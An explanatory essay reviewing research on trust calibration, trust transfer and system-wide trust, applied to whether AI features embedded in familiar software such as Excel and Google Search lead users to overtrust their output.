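# How placing AI output inside familiar, trusted software changes how far people trust it

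## What it means to trust a software feature the right amount

Generative AI is software that composes new text, formulas or images on request, and companies have been building it into products that people already used every day. Google shows AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, among its search results, and Microsoft has put its assistant Copilot inside Excel. Phones, legal databases and patient-record systems have gained similar features. The older product is the *host product*. The *embedded AI feature* is the generative model together with the retrieval, instructions and display through which the host product presents its output. Most users formed their opinion of the host before the feature existed, and if that opinion carries over to the feature, they may believe the AI's output more than its accuracy warrants.

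Familiar software features and the AI features added beside them go wrong in different ways. Excel's SUM function returns the same total for the same cells every time, and a traditional search page lists sources and leaves the reader to judge them. A generative model can produce a false answer that reads as smoothly as a true one. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* warns that Copilot explains its formulas in fluent, grammatical language, "but the content can be inaccurate", and that in editing mode it changes the workbook directly. For about a year, preview users could also type =COPILOT in a cell where they would otherwise have typed =SUM. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* warned that results might change over time even with the same arguments, and directed anyone who needed accuracy or reproducibility to the native formulas. Microsoft withdrew the function in September 2026 but kept the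 side pane, according to its notice *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026). Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* similarly warns that AI responses may include mistakes. Both companies disclose the difference, but users may not act on it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary for this problem comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews that research, and people who study AI still cite it for its definitions. It opens with examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and missed out on their potential benefits.

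Lee and See treat *trust* as an attitude, the user's expectation that a system will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the user stands to lose something. *Reliance* is a behaviour, acting on the system's output. They distinguish the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. A person may trust a tool but lack the time to set it up, or distrust it but use it anyway because they have even less confidence in their own ability. An analyst who doubts Copilot but has a deadline in ten minutes may well accept its formula.

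*Calibration* is how closely trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See explain it with a diagram that plots capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line where the two match. The area above the line is *overtrust*, where trust exceeds capability, and it can lead people to use the system where they should not. The area below the line is *distrust*, which can lead people to give up useful help. More trust is not an improvement in itself, because for a weak system it moves the user further from the diagonal.

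Two further terms describe how fine-grained trust is. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes higher from lower capability. On the diagram, resolution is poor when a wide stretch of the horizontal axis maps onto a narrow stretch of the vertical one, so that a system could get much worse and its users would trust it only slightly less. *Functional specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function of a system instead of the whole. A user with high functional specificity might trust Excel's arithmetic completely, its chart suggestions fairly well and Copilot's summaries hardly at all. With low functional specificity there is one level of trust, for "Excel", and everything in the window gets it. (Lee and See add a temporal version, how quickly trust follows changes in capability. It matters here too, because companies replace the model behind a feature while the button stays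 where it was.)

The worry about host products is justified only if users hold one attitude towards the whole product (low functional specificity), the host's long record dominates that attitude, and the AI feature is less reliable than the record suggests. If the feature were as accurate as the rest of the product, a single attitude would do no harm.

Lee and See describe several ways trust forms, and one of them may explain how familiar software affects trust in the AI output inside it. People can judge something they have never used by the category it seems to belong to, just as we trust an engineer we have never met because of the training and regulation behind the title. Lee and See warn that people who put automation in the wrong category can expect too much of it. The survey in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) found that 54% of people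 who knew of ChatGPT but had never used it ranked it among their three most trusted AI platforms. The figure for Google's Gemini was 60%. Brand recognition, the explanation suggested in the paper, is a reasonable one. But respondents were rating platforms, partly on how they handle personal information, and were not asked to judge any answers.

There is also evidence against the worry. In the factory simulations that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in other, similar controllers that worked independently of it. The operators did not show *system-wide trust*, in which people treat several components as one unit and let the performance of one affect their trust in the others. Lee and See conclude that the degree of functional specificity depends on the information displayed and on people's goals. A person reading a paragraph on a results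 page has less information for judging components separately than an operator watching separate controllers run separate pumps.

### What misplaced trust costs

An illustration with invented numbers shows how a modest error in trust can turn into a bad decision. Suppose a user's trust in an AI answer, expressed as the probability that the answer is right, is a weighted average of two things:

t = w·h + (1 − w)·m

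Suppose h is the reliability of the host product, m is the accuracy of the AI feature, and w is the weight the user gives to the host. If h = 0.99, m = 0.91 and w = 0.75, the accuracy the user expects from the feature is t = wh + (1 − w)m = 0.7425 + 0.2275 = 0.97. The user believes 3 answers in 100 are wrong, when 9 are.

Suppose an undetected error leads to 20 minutes of rework, and a check that always finds the error takes 1 minute. A user who puts the chance of an error at 3% expects to lose 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 minutes by accepting the answer unchecked, which is less than the check would take, so they skip it. But the true chance is 9%, which makes the expected loss 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 minutes, and the check would have been worth making. The user weighed the two options correctly but started from the wrong probability.

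With these values, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 5%, so the user skips the check whenever t is above 0.95. With the same h and m, t is above 0.95 for any w above 0.5. The weight also reduces resolution. At w = 0.75, only a quarter of any change in the AI's accuracy shows up in the user's trust. If an update cut the feature's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.84, trust would fall only from 0.97 to just above 0.95, so the user would still skip the check, while the true expected loss would rise to 3.2. In this model, low functional specificity is enough to produce poor resolution, which is one reason the two ideas are easy to confuse.

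By the same formula, an unreliable program could make people distrust a good AI feature. If a feature that is right 96% of the time is put into a program with a reliability of 0.80, trust comes out at 0.84. The user then gives up 1 on every check to avoid a true expected loss of 0.8.

Overtrust also doesn't always lead to a mistake. If the same 96% feature is in the original host, trust is about 0.98, which is too high, but skipping the check is still the right choice because the true expected loss is only 0.8. Lee and See point out that some operators who appear to watch their machines too little may be balancing the effort of monitoring against the probability of failure, and that it can be sensible to rely on imperfect automation knowing that some outcomes will be wrong. *Overreliance* here means acting on output that is wrong, so even a perfectly calibrated person will sometimes overrely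 for good reasons.

The least realistic assumption is that the check always works. If it caught only half of the errors, it would use 1 to save an average of 0.9, and the user would be right to skip it after all. Inspection misses some errors altogether. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of court rules on AI, separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling case the tool left out. A lawyer can look up the citation, but finding the missing case requires redoing the research that the tool was supposed to replace.

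### What a study has to vary and measure

The weight w is unknown, and a survey that asks people how far they trust Copilot cannot measure it, because high trust could come from the host software, the AI company's reputation, fluent prose or a general belief that computers are right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that reliance on an AI adviser tended to be high from the earliest trials and fell only when people saw evidence of its errors. That adviser was not built into a spreadsheet or search page, so overreliance on AI in Excel does not prove that Excel caused it.

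To show a host effect, an experimenter must change only the host. For example, the experimenter could randomly assign people to read the same answer in either a familiar search page or an unfamiliar window. Comparing two real products is not enough, because they usually also differ in model, answer length, links and wording.

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant on a Reddit page. They varied whether the assistant displayed one function or three, and whether it gave a short rationale for its output. Displaying three functions made it seem more versatile, but no other main effect of the two changes survived statistical correction. The study measured only attitudes, and every participant saw the assistant on Reddit, so it cannot show how the platform itself affected those attitudes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed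 AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI advisers that organisations offer to the public, and describes the effect of a branded interface on users' calibration as understudied.

If placing an AI feature in familiar software changes how often people accept its answers, that alone does not show that their trust is miscalibrated. Accepting more answers is an improvement if people had been rejecting good ones. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) states the standard view that trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers therefore usually test calibration by varying how trustworthy the system is and checking whether reliance changes accordingly. For an embedded feature, they must include both right and wrong answers in every host application and count acceptance of each kind separately.

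Many studies report crude measures, such as trust ratings or how often people agree with the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. They argue that neither measure can show this, since someone who agrees with everything the AI suggests scores highly on both.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people made judgments with AI advice, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people and was right, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases and switched in about 20%. Overall, they switched a little under 30% of the time. If placing the AI inside trusted software raised that rate to 40%, the rate alone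 would not show whether people were following more of the good advice or more of the bad. These results are also a reason not to assume that people always believe machines too readily, because the more common error here was to ignore a correct answer.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how people pick out a signal from noise, gives the two rates a compact form. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI-assisted work. Let H be the share of errors that a reader corrects and F the share of true statements that the reader wrongly changes. With z as the function that turns a proportion into a score on the normal curve,

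d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ measures how well readers tell errors from true statements, and c measures how much they let through. In another invented case, readers using a plain window correct 70% of the errors and wrongly change 20% of the true statements. When the same text appears in a familiar product, they correct 50% and wrongly change about 9%. d′ is about 1.37 in both windows, but c rises from 0.16 to 0.68, so the familiar product has made readers more lenient without changing how well they tell errors from true statements. On this account, overreliance means being too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion means being too strict. Judging whether readers trust the product too much or too little therefore requires knowing the stakes as well as the two rates. The extra leniency is probably a mistake if missing an error is twenty times as bad as having to check,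 but it hardly matters if the text is about ice-cream flavours.

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered first, then saw the AI's advice, then had a chance to revise. The first answer lets researchers distinguish people whom the AI persuaded from those who already agreed with it. But people seldom write down their own answer before they search, and asking them to do so may make them more critical than usual. Using a comparison group that never sees the AI answer is less intrusive, but it shows only average differences and can't identify which individuals changed their minds.

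Researchers also need to measure checking separately from reliance. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification and reliance, and point out that nearly every study measures reliance but few measure the steps before it. If people accept more wrong answers in the familiar product, it matters whether they never opened a source or opened one and missed the error.

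The remaining design choice is whether to give participants feedback, and it may matter most for how well a result carries over to ordinary use. When Jones and colleagues told people the correct answer after each conversation, people followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference. An experiment that reveals the right answer after every question would therefore teach participants to calibrate their trust. This could make a host effect fade in the experiment even though it would persist in ordinary work, where people may never learn that a summary was wrong.

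## How trust passes from a known company to an unknown one

Before search pages carried AI answers, researchers asked why people would give a credit card number to an online shop they had never heard of. One explanation was *trust transfer*, in which people trust something unfamiliar because it seems connected to something they already trust. Stewart (1999), in *Transference as a Means of Building Trust in World Wide Web Sites*, cites offline examples of transfer, including clothing firms that did business with strangers because a mutual contact vouched for them, and cab drivers who distrusted passengers associated with a bad neighbourhood, even when the passengers were standing somewhere else.

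### A trusted magazine and an invented shop

Stewart planned an experiment in which people would shop for a laptop. They would first read a copy of a website that most people trusted, such as PC Magazine's, with no link, one link or several links to shops that Stewart had invented. They would then visit one of two versions of a shop's site, identical except that one showed a picture of a building. Stewart meant to assign at least 180 people at random to the six combinations of link condition and shop version.

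The reasoning came from balance theory, a psychological theory of how people keep their attitudes consistent. Each of the three relations between a shopper, a magazine and a shop is either positive or negative, and the triad is balanced when the product of the signs is positive. If the shopper trusts the magazine (+) and the magazine seems to be associated with the shop (+), only trusting the shop (+) keeps the balance. A shopper who distrusts the shop can restore balance by coming to trust it, losing trust in the magazine, or deciding that the two have little to do with each other. When a company puts its own name on an AI feature, users can no longer easily decide that the company and the feature are unrelated.

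Stewart (2003), in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, proposed that a link from a known organisation's website can lead people to trust an unknown shop because they think the two do business with each other (*perceived interaction*) or are alike (*perceived similarity*). In the experiment, a link strengthened both impressions. People with stronger impressions of either kind tended to see the shop as more trustworthy, and those who saw it as more trustworthy were more willing to buy from it.

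Stewart separately tested the effect of showing a picture of a building. High-street shops operate under laws and customs that people know, but in 1999 the public recognised few that applied to the web. Stewart expected a picture of physical premises to give people some of the confidence in the website that they had in high-street shops, and those who saw it did report a stronger intention to buy. Yet such a picture is weak evidence that a laptop will arrive or work. A familiar toolbar is also weak evidence that a generated formula is right. It could be just as persuasive, but Stewart did not test that.

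Stewart assigned the links at random, so there is causal evidence that they changed people's impressions. The evidence that those impressions then affected trust is only correlational, because impressions can't be assigned at random. People who saw the two organisations as close may have been more trusting to begin with. Stewart planned to control for people's general readiness to trust, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

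*An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction of Hypertext Links* (Stewart and Zhang, 2002) describes a later pretest with 114 usable responses, in which the two routes also differed. A link raised perceived interaction by 7.59 points on the study's scale but made no reliable difference to perceived similarity, and only perceived interaction predicted trust in the shop. The coefficients were modest, at 0.21 from interaction to trust and 0.29 from trust to intention to buy. If they are standardised, as is usual in this kind of model, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived interaction goes with a rise of only 0.21 × 0.29 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations in intention to buy through trust.

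Copilot in Excel would rate high on interaction and perhaps low on similarity, because although Microsoft makes both Copilot and Excel, composing a summary is not much like adding up a column. If interaction matters more than similarity, trust in Excel may still spread to Copilot.

### When separate things look like one

Psychologists use the term *entitativity* for how much separate things look like one group. Two of its main indicators are perceived interaction and similarity. Stewart and Zhang draw on research showing that people quickly form an impression of a tight group and then interpret new information to fit it. A judgment about one member therefore affects the judgment of the next. Families and teams with a shared task look most like single units, and a queue at a bank looks least like one. Groups that last a long time and are hard to join or leave tend to have higher entitativity.

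An AI feature that carries its host's name is tied to the host much more closely than Stewart's shop was to the magazine. Shoppers had to leave the magazine to reach the shop, which had its own name and website, whereas an AI Overview appears on Google's page under Google's name. If trust transfer keeps growing with entitativity (how much two things seem to form a single unit), it should be very strong here. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments tested two things so closely joined.

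Readers may also not notice that the AI feature is separate from the rest of the page. *Unpacking the dynamics of generative AI use in our daily lives* (2026) describes how unclear it is whether people who trust generative AI are trusting the company, the many people and firms behind the model, or the agent on the screen. Someone who thinks "Google says so" is trusting Google. They may behave the same way as if they had transferred trust from Google to the feature, but a note explaining how the feature relates to the rest of the page would first have to make them notice that the feature is separate.

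The reader may instead group the feature with other AIs. *The AI Double Standard* (2024), a paper about moral judgments, proposes that people may see all AIs as one homogeneous group, so that one AI's wrongdoing counts against the rest. A reader who thinks of an AI Overview mainly as "AI" might then doubt it because of a bad experience with a chatbot. Entitativity predicts that trust spreads within a group, but not which group a reader will put an embedded feature in.

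The order in which people encounter the two companies may also matter. Stewart and Zhang set out two competing predictions for a link from an unknown shop to a trusted magazine. If people's first impression shapes their view of both, meeting the shop first should lower trust in the magazine. If trust always passes from the better-known company to the other, the shop should gain trust whichever way the link points. Most adults met Google's search results years before its AI answers, so both predictions imply that the search results should raise their trust in the AI answers. The first-impression prediction doesn't imply this for a child who meets both at once.

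### What the better-known party can lose

Stewart later found, in *How Hypertext Links Influence Consumer Perceptions to Build and Degrade Trust Online* (2006), that when people inferred a relationship between two organisations from a link, they trusted the less reputable one more and the more reputable one less. The size of both effects depended on the reputation of the organisation that sent the link. A respected company can therefore lose trust by attaching its name to something weaker. The BBC's complaint about false headlines in Apple's AI summaries of news notifications involved the same risk.

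The host's loss of credibility may not protect users, even though it leaves the host with less credibility to pass on. In the previous section's invented example, the host's record had three-quarters of the weight, and the user skipped checking whenever the expected accuracy was above 0.95. Suppose the association lowers the user's estimate of the host from 0.99 to 0.97, while the feature's accuracy stays at 0.91. Expected accuracy becomes 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.91 = 0.955, so the user still skips the check and overtrusts the feature.

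The 2006 study also compared links presented as advertisements with links presented as going to a partner, and found no effect. This was surprising, because anyone with enough money can buy an advertisement, whereas a partnership suggests a closer tie. In the 2002 pretest, people saw slightly more interaction behind a partner link than behind an advertising link, but the gap was only 1.80 points, less than a quarter of the gap between having a link and having none. Apparently the presence of a connection mattered much more than its stated nature. I would not apply this to warnings about AI errors, because they concern reliability, not the relationship between two companies.

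### Links in a crowd

Search pages show many names at once, so the links around a company's link may also affect how far people trust it. Stewart and Malaga (2003), in *Links Are Everywhere*, asked people to evaluate a travel company's website after seeing its link either alone or in a list. The other companies in the list were either well known, such as Orbitz and Southwest Airlines, or invented. Some people read that the listed companies worked together, while others read that they were a random selection.

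In a pilot with 52 people, mean trust in an unfamiliar company was 48.89 when its link appeared alone, 53.56 when it appeared among links to famous companies and 45.57 among links to unknown ones. The overall effect of the list was statistically significant, but comparisons between individual pairs of conditions were not, and with so few people the size of the effect is very uncertain. Telling people that the companies worked together did not reliably make them perceive more interaction between the companies, even though a check showed that they had taken in the descriptions. Stating the relationship seems to have had little effect, as with the advertising label.

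In *Contrast and Assimilation Effects on Consumers' Trust in Internet Companies*, Stewart and Malaga (2009) reported an experiment in which unfamiliar companies could seem more trustworthy when shown with familiar ones. This is *assimilation*, in which a judgment moves towards the surroundings. Familiar companies could benefit from *contrast*, in which a judgment moves away from the surroundings, because a well-known company looked better to inexperienced consumers when they saw it among unknown ones.

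The contrast result seems to conflict with the 2006 finding that the more reputable party suffers. Both may hold because a link implies a relationship, while a list may only put names side by side. An assistant that Microsoft builds into Excel is more like a link, and a page of third-party add-ons is more like a list. Microsoft could therefore lose trust from a poor Copilot but gain it from other firms' poor add-ons, though these studies tested neither case.

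### From buying a laptop to believing an answer

The shopping experiments show that a small sign of connection can change a first impression. They can't show overtrust, because the shops were fictitious and had no actual reliability to compare with participants' trust. Stewart also warned in 1999 that people may overstate their willingness to buy when no money changes hands.

Stewart also measured a different kind of trust, one that combined beliefs about competence, benevolence, honesty and predictability. A reader can be sure that Google means well and still doubt that a particular paragraph is correct. These beliefs can vary separately. Mao and colleagues measured trust in their Reddit assistant and found that, after accounting for how intelligent it seemed, people who saw it as more person-like also rated it as more benevolent, but not reliably as more able or principled.

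How easily trust transfers may depend on why people trust the host. Stewart suggested that trust based on working out what someone stands to gain or lose would transfer less easily, because an associate may not have the same incentives. Many people trust a spreadsheet because it has always added up correctly and they predict that it will continue to. The experiment did not compare reasons for trusting, so it cannot show whether trust based on past performance carries over to a feature with no such record.

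Recent work on AI uses the theory of trust transfer more often than it tests it. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that trust in the internet, phones and search engines can carry over to generative AI, and cite earlier evidence that transfer is stronger between similar tasks. By that reasoning, trust would pass more easily from a search engine to its AI answers than from a spreadsheet to a chatbot inside it. But they used their own surveys in China and the United States to build a questionnaire and sort users into types, with transfer as background theory.

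Wang and Zhu (2026), in *From institutional trust to AI adoption*, studied AI in Chinese public services. Most of their respondents were citizens simulated by the language model Claude Opus 4.6. Among these, trust in government predicted trust in the AI service with a coefficient of 0.607. Among 182 real public-administration students, the coefficient was 0.357. The human figure is better evidence, because the simulated one reflects how a language model connects the two ideas. It is still a correlation between attitudes, since the scenarios varied who delivered the service and how risky it was, but not how much people trusted the government.

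*The Persuasive Power of AI Avatars Through Trust Transfer* (2025) also reports correlations between attitudes, from a survey of 378 people. It examines trust passing in the opposite direction, from an AI salesperson to the product on sale, and again measures the intention to buy.

Correlations like these could also arise because some people are more trusting of everything. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) helps check this because it surveyed 116 people at a German university who used both ChatGPT and a chatbot with the university's logo and colours. GPT-4o was the university chatbot's default model and also powered ChatGPT at the time. Respondents reported more trust in the university's version and said they noticed fewer made-up facts in it.

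That extra trust was not largest among the people who trusted the university most, though it should have been if it came from the university. People who trusted the university more also tended to trust both chatbots more, to a similar degree, which looks more like a general readiness to trust than transfer from the institution. Researchers who ask only about the institution's own AI cannot tell the two apart. The preference for the university chatbot also cannot be attributed to branding alone, because the university promised stricter data protection, set the model to give less variable answers, and left out the warning about mistakes that ChatGPT showed below its text box. Hannig and colleagues surveyed existing users and did not assign anyone to a chatbot.

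The consumer survey in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* gives another reason to doubt that an old name is enough to decide whom people trust. Among people who knew of Claude, from the much younger company Anthropic, but had not used it, only 41% placed it in their top three, compared with 60% for Gemini. Yet among people who ranked both, 66% placed Claude above Gemini, and 61% placed ChatGPT above Microsoft's Copilot. This fits a theory of initial trust in which a famous name helps most before people have other information to judge by. But people choose which assistants to use, so those who like Claude may have been inclined to trust it anyway.

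Wadhwa and colleagues ran an experiment that measured what the shopping studies could not. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), they showed 61 community health workers in rural India mock-ups of a chatbot under four identities: a plain information bot, a bot reporting what most local health workers do, a bot telling stories from a fellow worker, and a bot speaking for the health department. The underlying advice was the same across identities, and half of it was wrong. Workers said whether they would follow each piece of advice, and the researchers scored each identity by

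P(follow | correct) − P(follow | incorrect).

A worker who follows everything scores zero, and so does one who follows nothing.

The workers preferred the bot presented as a fellow worker. Their odds of choosing it were 7.4 times those of choosing the plain bot, compared with 0.4 times for the bot presented as the health department. But the fellow-worker bot led them to follow more wrong advice, while the health-department bot helped them tell right advice from wrong, especially in difficult cases such as a family's resistance to a hospital birth. An authoritative name made these workers more careful, which is the opposite of what a simple account of trust transfer would predict. They may have been unusually able to notice errors, because they had been trained in official guidance and could recognise when the bot contradicted it. Someone asking a search engine about an unfamiliar illness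 has no such knowledge to check the answer against.

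## How people judge one unreliable part of a larger system

The shopping experiments were about links between separate companies, but psychologists who study people operating automated machinery have tested trust within a single system where one part starts to fail and the others keep working. Operators with *component-specific trust* judge each part by its own performance, so they lose trust only in the failing part. Operators with *system-wide trust* also lose some trust in the parts that still work.

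### Pumps and gauges

In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray had operators run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, which they could control by hand or leave to the automation. One subsystem occasionally failed to act, while the other two performed perfectly. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe the result as component-specific trust, because operators' trust in the reliable subsystems did not depend on how the unreliable one behaved.

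Muir and Moray got a more qualified result from a similar simulation in 1996. According to Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, distrust spread to parts that were structurally, functionally or causally related to the faulty one, but not to the whole system. If the same applies to Excel and Copilot, how far opinions of one affect opinions of the other should depend on how closely related the user thinks they are. Someone who knows that a language model writes the summary and ordinary code adds up the column can judge them separately, while someone who doesn't know this sees both as part of the same workbook.

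In experiments with cockpit instruments, by contrast, a less reliable aid lowered trust in a perfect one. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people do a tracking task that simulated flying a drone while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid whose advice participants could follow or ignore. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable depending on the condition, according to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the system instead of judging each aid separately.

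With only two gauges, one faulty aid is half the system, so its effect on trust in the other aid is perhaps unsurprising. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with a faulty aid. They also removed the second task, in case people had treated the aids as one only because they were busy. The effect remained. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) reports a closely similar experiment with four aids, each either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still pointed to largely system-wide trust.

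In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight, with one aid 70% reliable and the other seven 100% reliable. The unreliable aid still made people less willing to depend on the perfect ones, whether it raised false alarms or missed real faults, but false alarms had a larger effect. Ross also found that people were more forgiving of misses, agreeing with an aid's next correct recommendation 95% of the time after a miss and 80% after a false alarm. If people react to AI answers the same way, an invented citation will reduce trust in the feature more than the omission of a relevant case, even though the omission is harder for the user to find.

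Rice and colleagues also used surveys, asking 94 people to imagine a flight and 120 others to imagine a drive in a rental car. For about half of each group, the story included a failure, in which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake or the low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. The rest imagined the same trip without the failure. The failure lowered trust in unrelated devices such as the wing flaps or the antilock brakes. The overall effects were large (partial η² of 0.37 for the flight and 0.33 for the car), but they average the failed device with the four that worked, so they don't measure how much distrust spread. Of the personal characteristics tested, only a dislike of failing automation predicted who lost trust in the working devices. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, gave the oxygen-mask story to 392 people in the United States and India and found that the failure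 lowered trust in the pilots, the flight attendants and even the airline's chief executive.

I find the gauge experiments more convincing than the surveys as evidence of a mistake. Passengers who know nothing about the flaps may reasonably take a failed oxygen mask as a sign of poor maintenance, but the people watching gauges could see that the other aids were always right.

### Attempts to keep the parts separate

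If people judge a system's components as one because they can't tell how well each is performing, feedback on each component's performance should help. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw tested this in 2016 with a task in which people used drones to help identify targets. Lopez and colleagues report that the feedback stopped participants from trusting every component equally, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones.

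In 2018, Kluck and colleagues tested whether people would judge drones separately if the drones looked different. Half the participants worked with four drones that looked alike, and half with four that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Trust ratings and compliance with the drones' advice suggested that both groups trusted the drones as a system rather than individually. Lopez and colleagues suspect that people noticed the differences but still thought of each one as just another drone. Similarly, a coloured border or sparkle icon might not lead readers to judge an AI answer separately, since they can notice the marking and still think of the answer as Google's.

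Lopez and colleagues tried to make the parts of a system seem like different individuals. In their study, 82 undergraduates used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house. For each room, they could move a slider themselves or hand the job to a voice assistant. One group had a single assistant for the whole house, and the other had four, one per room, each with its own name and voice. After each round, the assistant said whether it had set the lights correctly.

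The automation in all four rooms was 100% reliable for the first 12 rounds. For the next 48, its reliability dropped to 60% in the living room and stayed at 100% in the others. Participants rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage, and the researchers counted how often participants used it. The table gives the averages, with the three reliable rooms combined.

| | All rooms reliable | Living room at 60% |
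|---|---|---|
| **One voice** | | |
| Trust in living room | 47 | 21 |
| Trust in other rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Use of living-room automation | 35% | 28% |
| Use of other rooms' automation | 34% | 51% |
| **Four voices** | | |
| Trust in living room | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in other rooms | 45 | 42 |
| Use of living-room automation | 35% | 22% |
| Use of other rooms' automation | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell reliably only for the living room. With one voice, trust changed for every room, but it rose for the three good rooms, the opposite of what happened with the gauges. Lopez and colleagues had not expected this, but they still interpreted it as system-wide trust because ratings of those three rooms changed when only the fourth room's reliability had changed.

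They also consider whether the one-voice group was simply learning. Every room had worked perfectly in the first stage but earned a trust rating of only about 46, so a rise to 65 brought trust closer to what the rooms could do. On this reading, the four-voice group's trust was more specific but worse calibrated, because the group still rated three perfect rooms at about 42. Giving an AI feature a separate identity could have the same result, with users clearly distinguishing the feature from the host software but still misjudging how good each is.

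The separate voices had no reliable effect on behaviour. Once the living-room automation became unreliable, people across both groups combined used it less and used the automation in the other rooms more. The number of voices made no significant difference to this pattern (p = 0.295). On average, only the one-voice group increased its use of the other rooms' automation, but usage varied widely between people, and with 41 in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

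Lopez and colleagues suggest that differences in how much freedom people had may explain why they trusted components separately in the plant and the smart home but mostly did not with the gauges and drones. Their own participants worked at their own pace on an easy task, and rated their confidence in doing it without help above 90 out of 100. Many of the experiments that found system-wide trust imposed time limits, difficult tasks or a second job, which may leave people little choice but to accept or reject the automation as a whole. Rice and Geels's single-task result suggests that workload isn't the full explanation. Time spent with the system may matter too, because Lee and Moray's experiments ran over several days and most of the others lasted under an hour. A person who has used Copilot for months may separate it from Excel better than a newcomer does, at least when they aren't under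 time pressure.

### Whether good parts raise trust in a bad one

Nearly all of this research is about a bad part lowering trust in good ones. The worry about host products runs in the opposite direction, from a reliable host up to a less reliable AI feature. If people really did replace separate records with a single average, both things would have to happen. In the eight-gauge experiment, the average reliability was

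(7 × 100% + 1 × 70%) / 8 = 96.25%.

Someone who applied that figure to every aid would underrate each perfect one by 3.75 points and overrate the bad one by 26.25. An AI feature is usually one new part among many old ones, so pure averaging would barely lower trust in the host software and would give the feature a lot of unearned trust. But people don't average that completely. In Lopez and colleagues' summary of the research, the faulty part loses the most trust and the reliable parts lose less, so participants must distinguish between the parts at least to some extent.

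To measure whether a strong aid raises trust in a weak one, an experimenter has to pair the same weak aid with a strong aid for some people and with another weak aid for others. Most of these designs lack that comparison. Ross included it in a doctoral experiment with usable data from 329 participants, and predicted that the strong aid would raise both trust in the weak aid and reliance on it.

Participants watched two video feeds at once from ground robots searching an office building. They had to decide whether each clip showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. Each feed had its own aid, which gave recommendations that were right either 75% or 95% of the time. Some participants had two 75% aids, some had two 95% aids, some had one of each, and a control group had none. Ross did not tell them how reliable the aids were. After 60 trials on each feed, they rated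 their trust in each aid on a nine-point scale.

The weak aid scored 6.03 beside a strong one and 5.59 beside another weak one. This is a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = 0.24). It was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04), which looks only for a change in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 cut-off. The strong aid scored 6.84 beside a weak one and 7.07 beside another strong one, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant.

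These scores give a very rough estimate of w, the weight on the host's record in the formula from the first section. Trust in two strong aids was 1.48 points higher than trust in two weak ones. Pairing a weak aid with a strong one raised trust in the weak aid by 0.44 points, about 30% of that gap. This suggests a w of about 0.30, below the 0.5 at which the hypothetical user stopped checking. But the scores are trust ratings, not probabilities of being right, and the strong companion was a second aid, not a host product. The data are also consistent with anything from no effect to a w of about 0.6.

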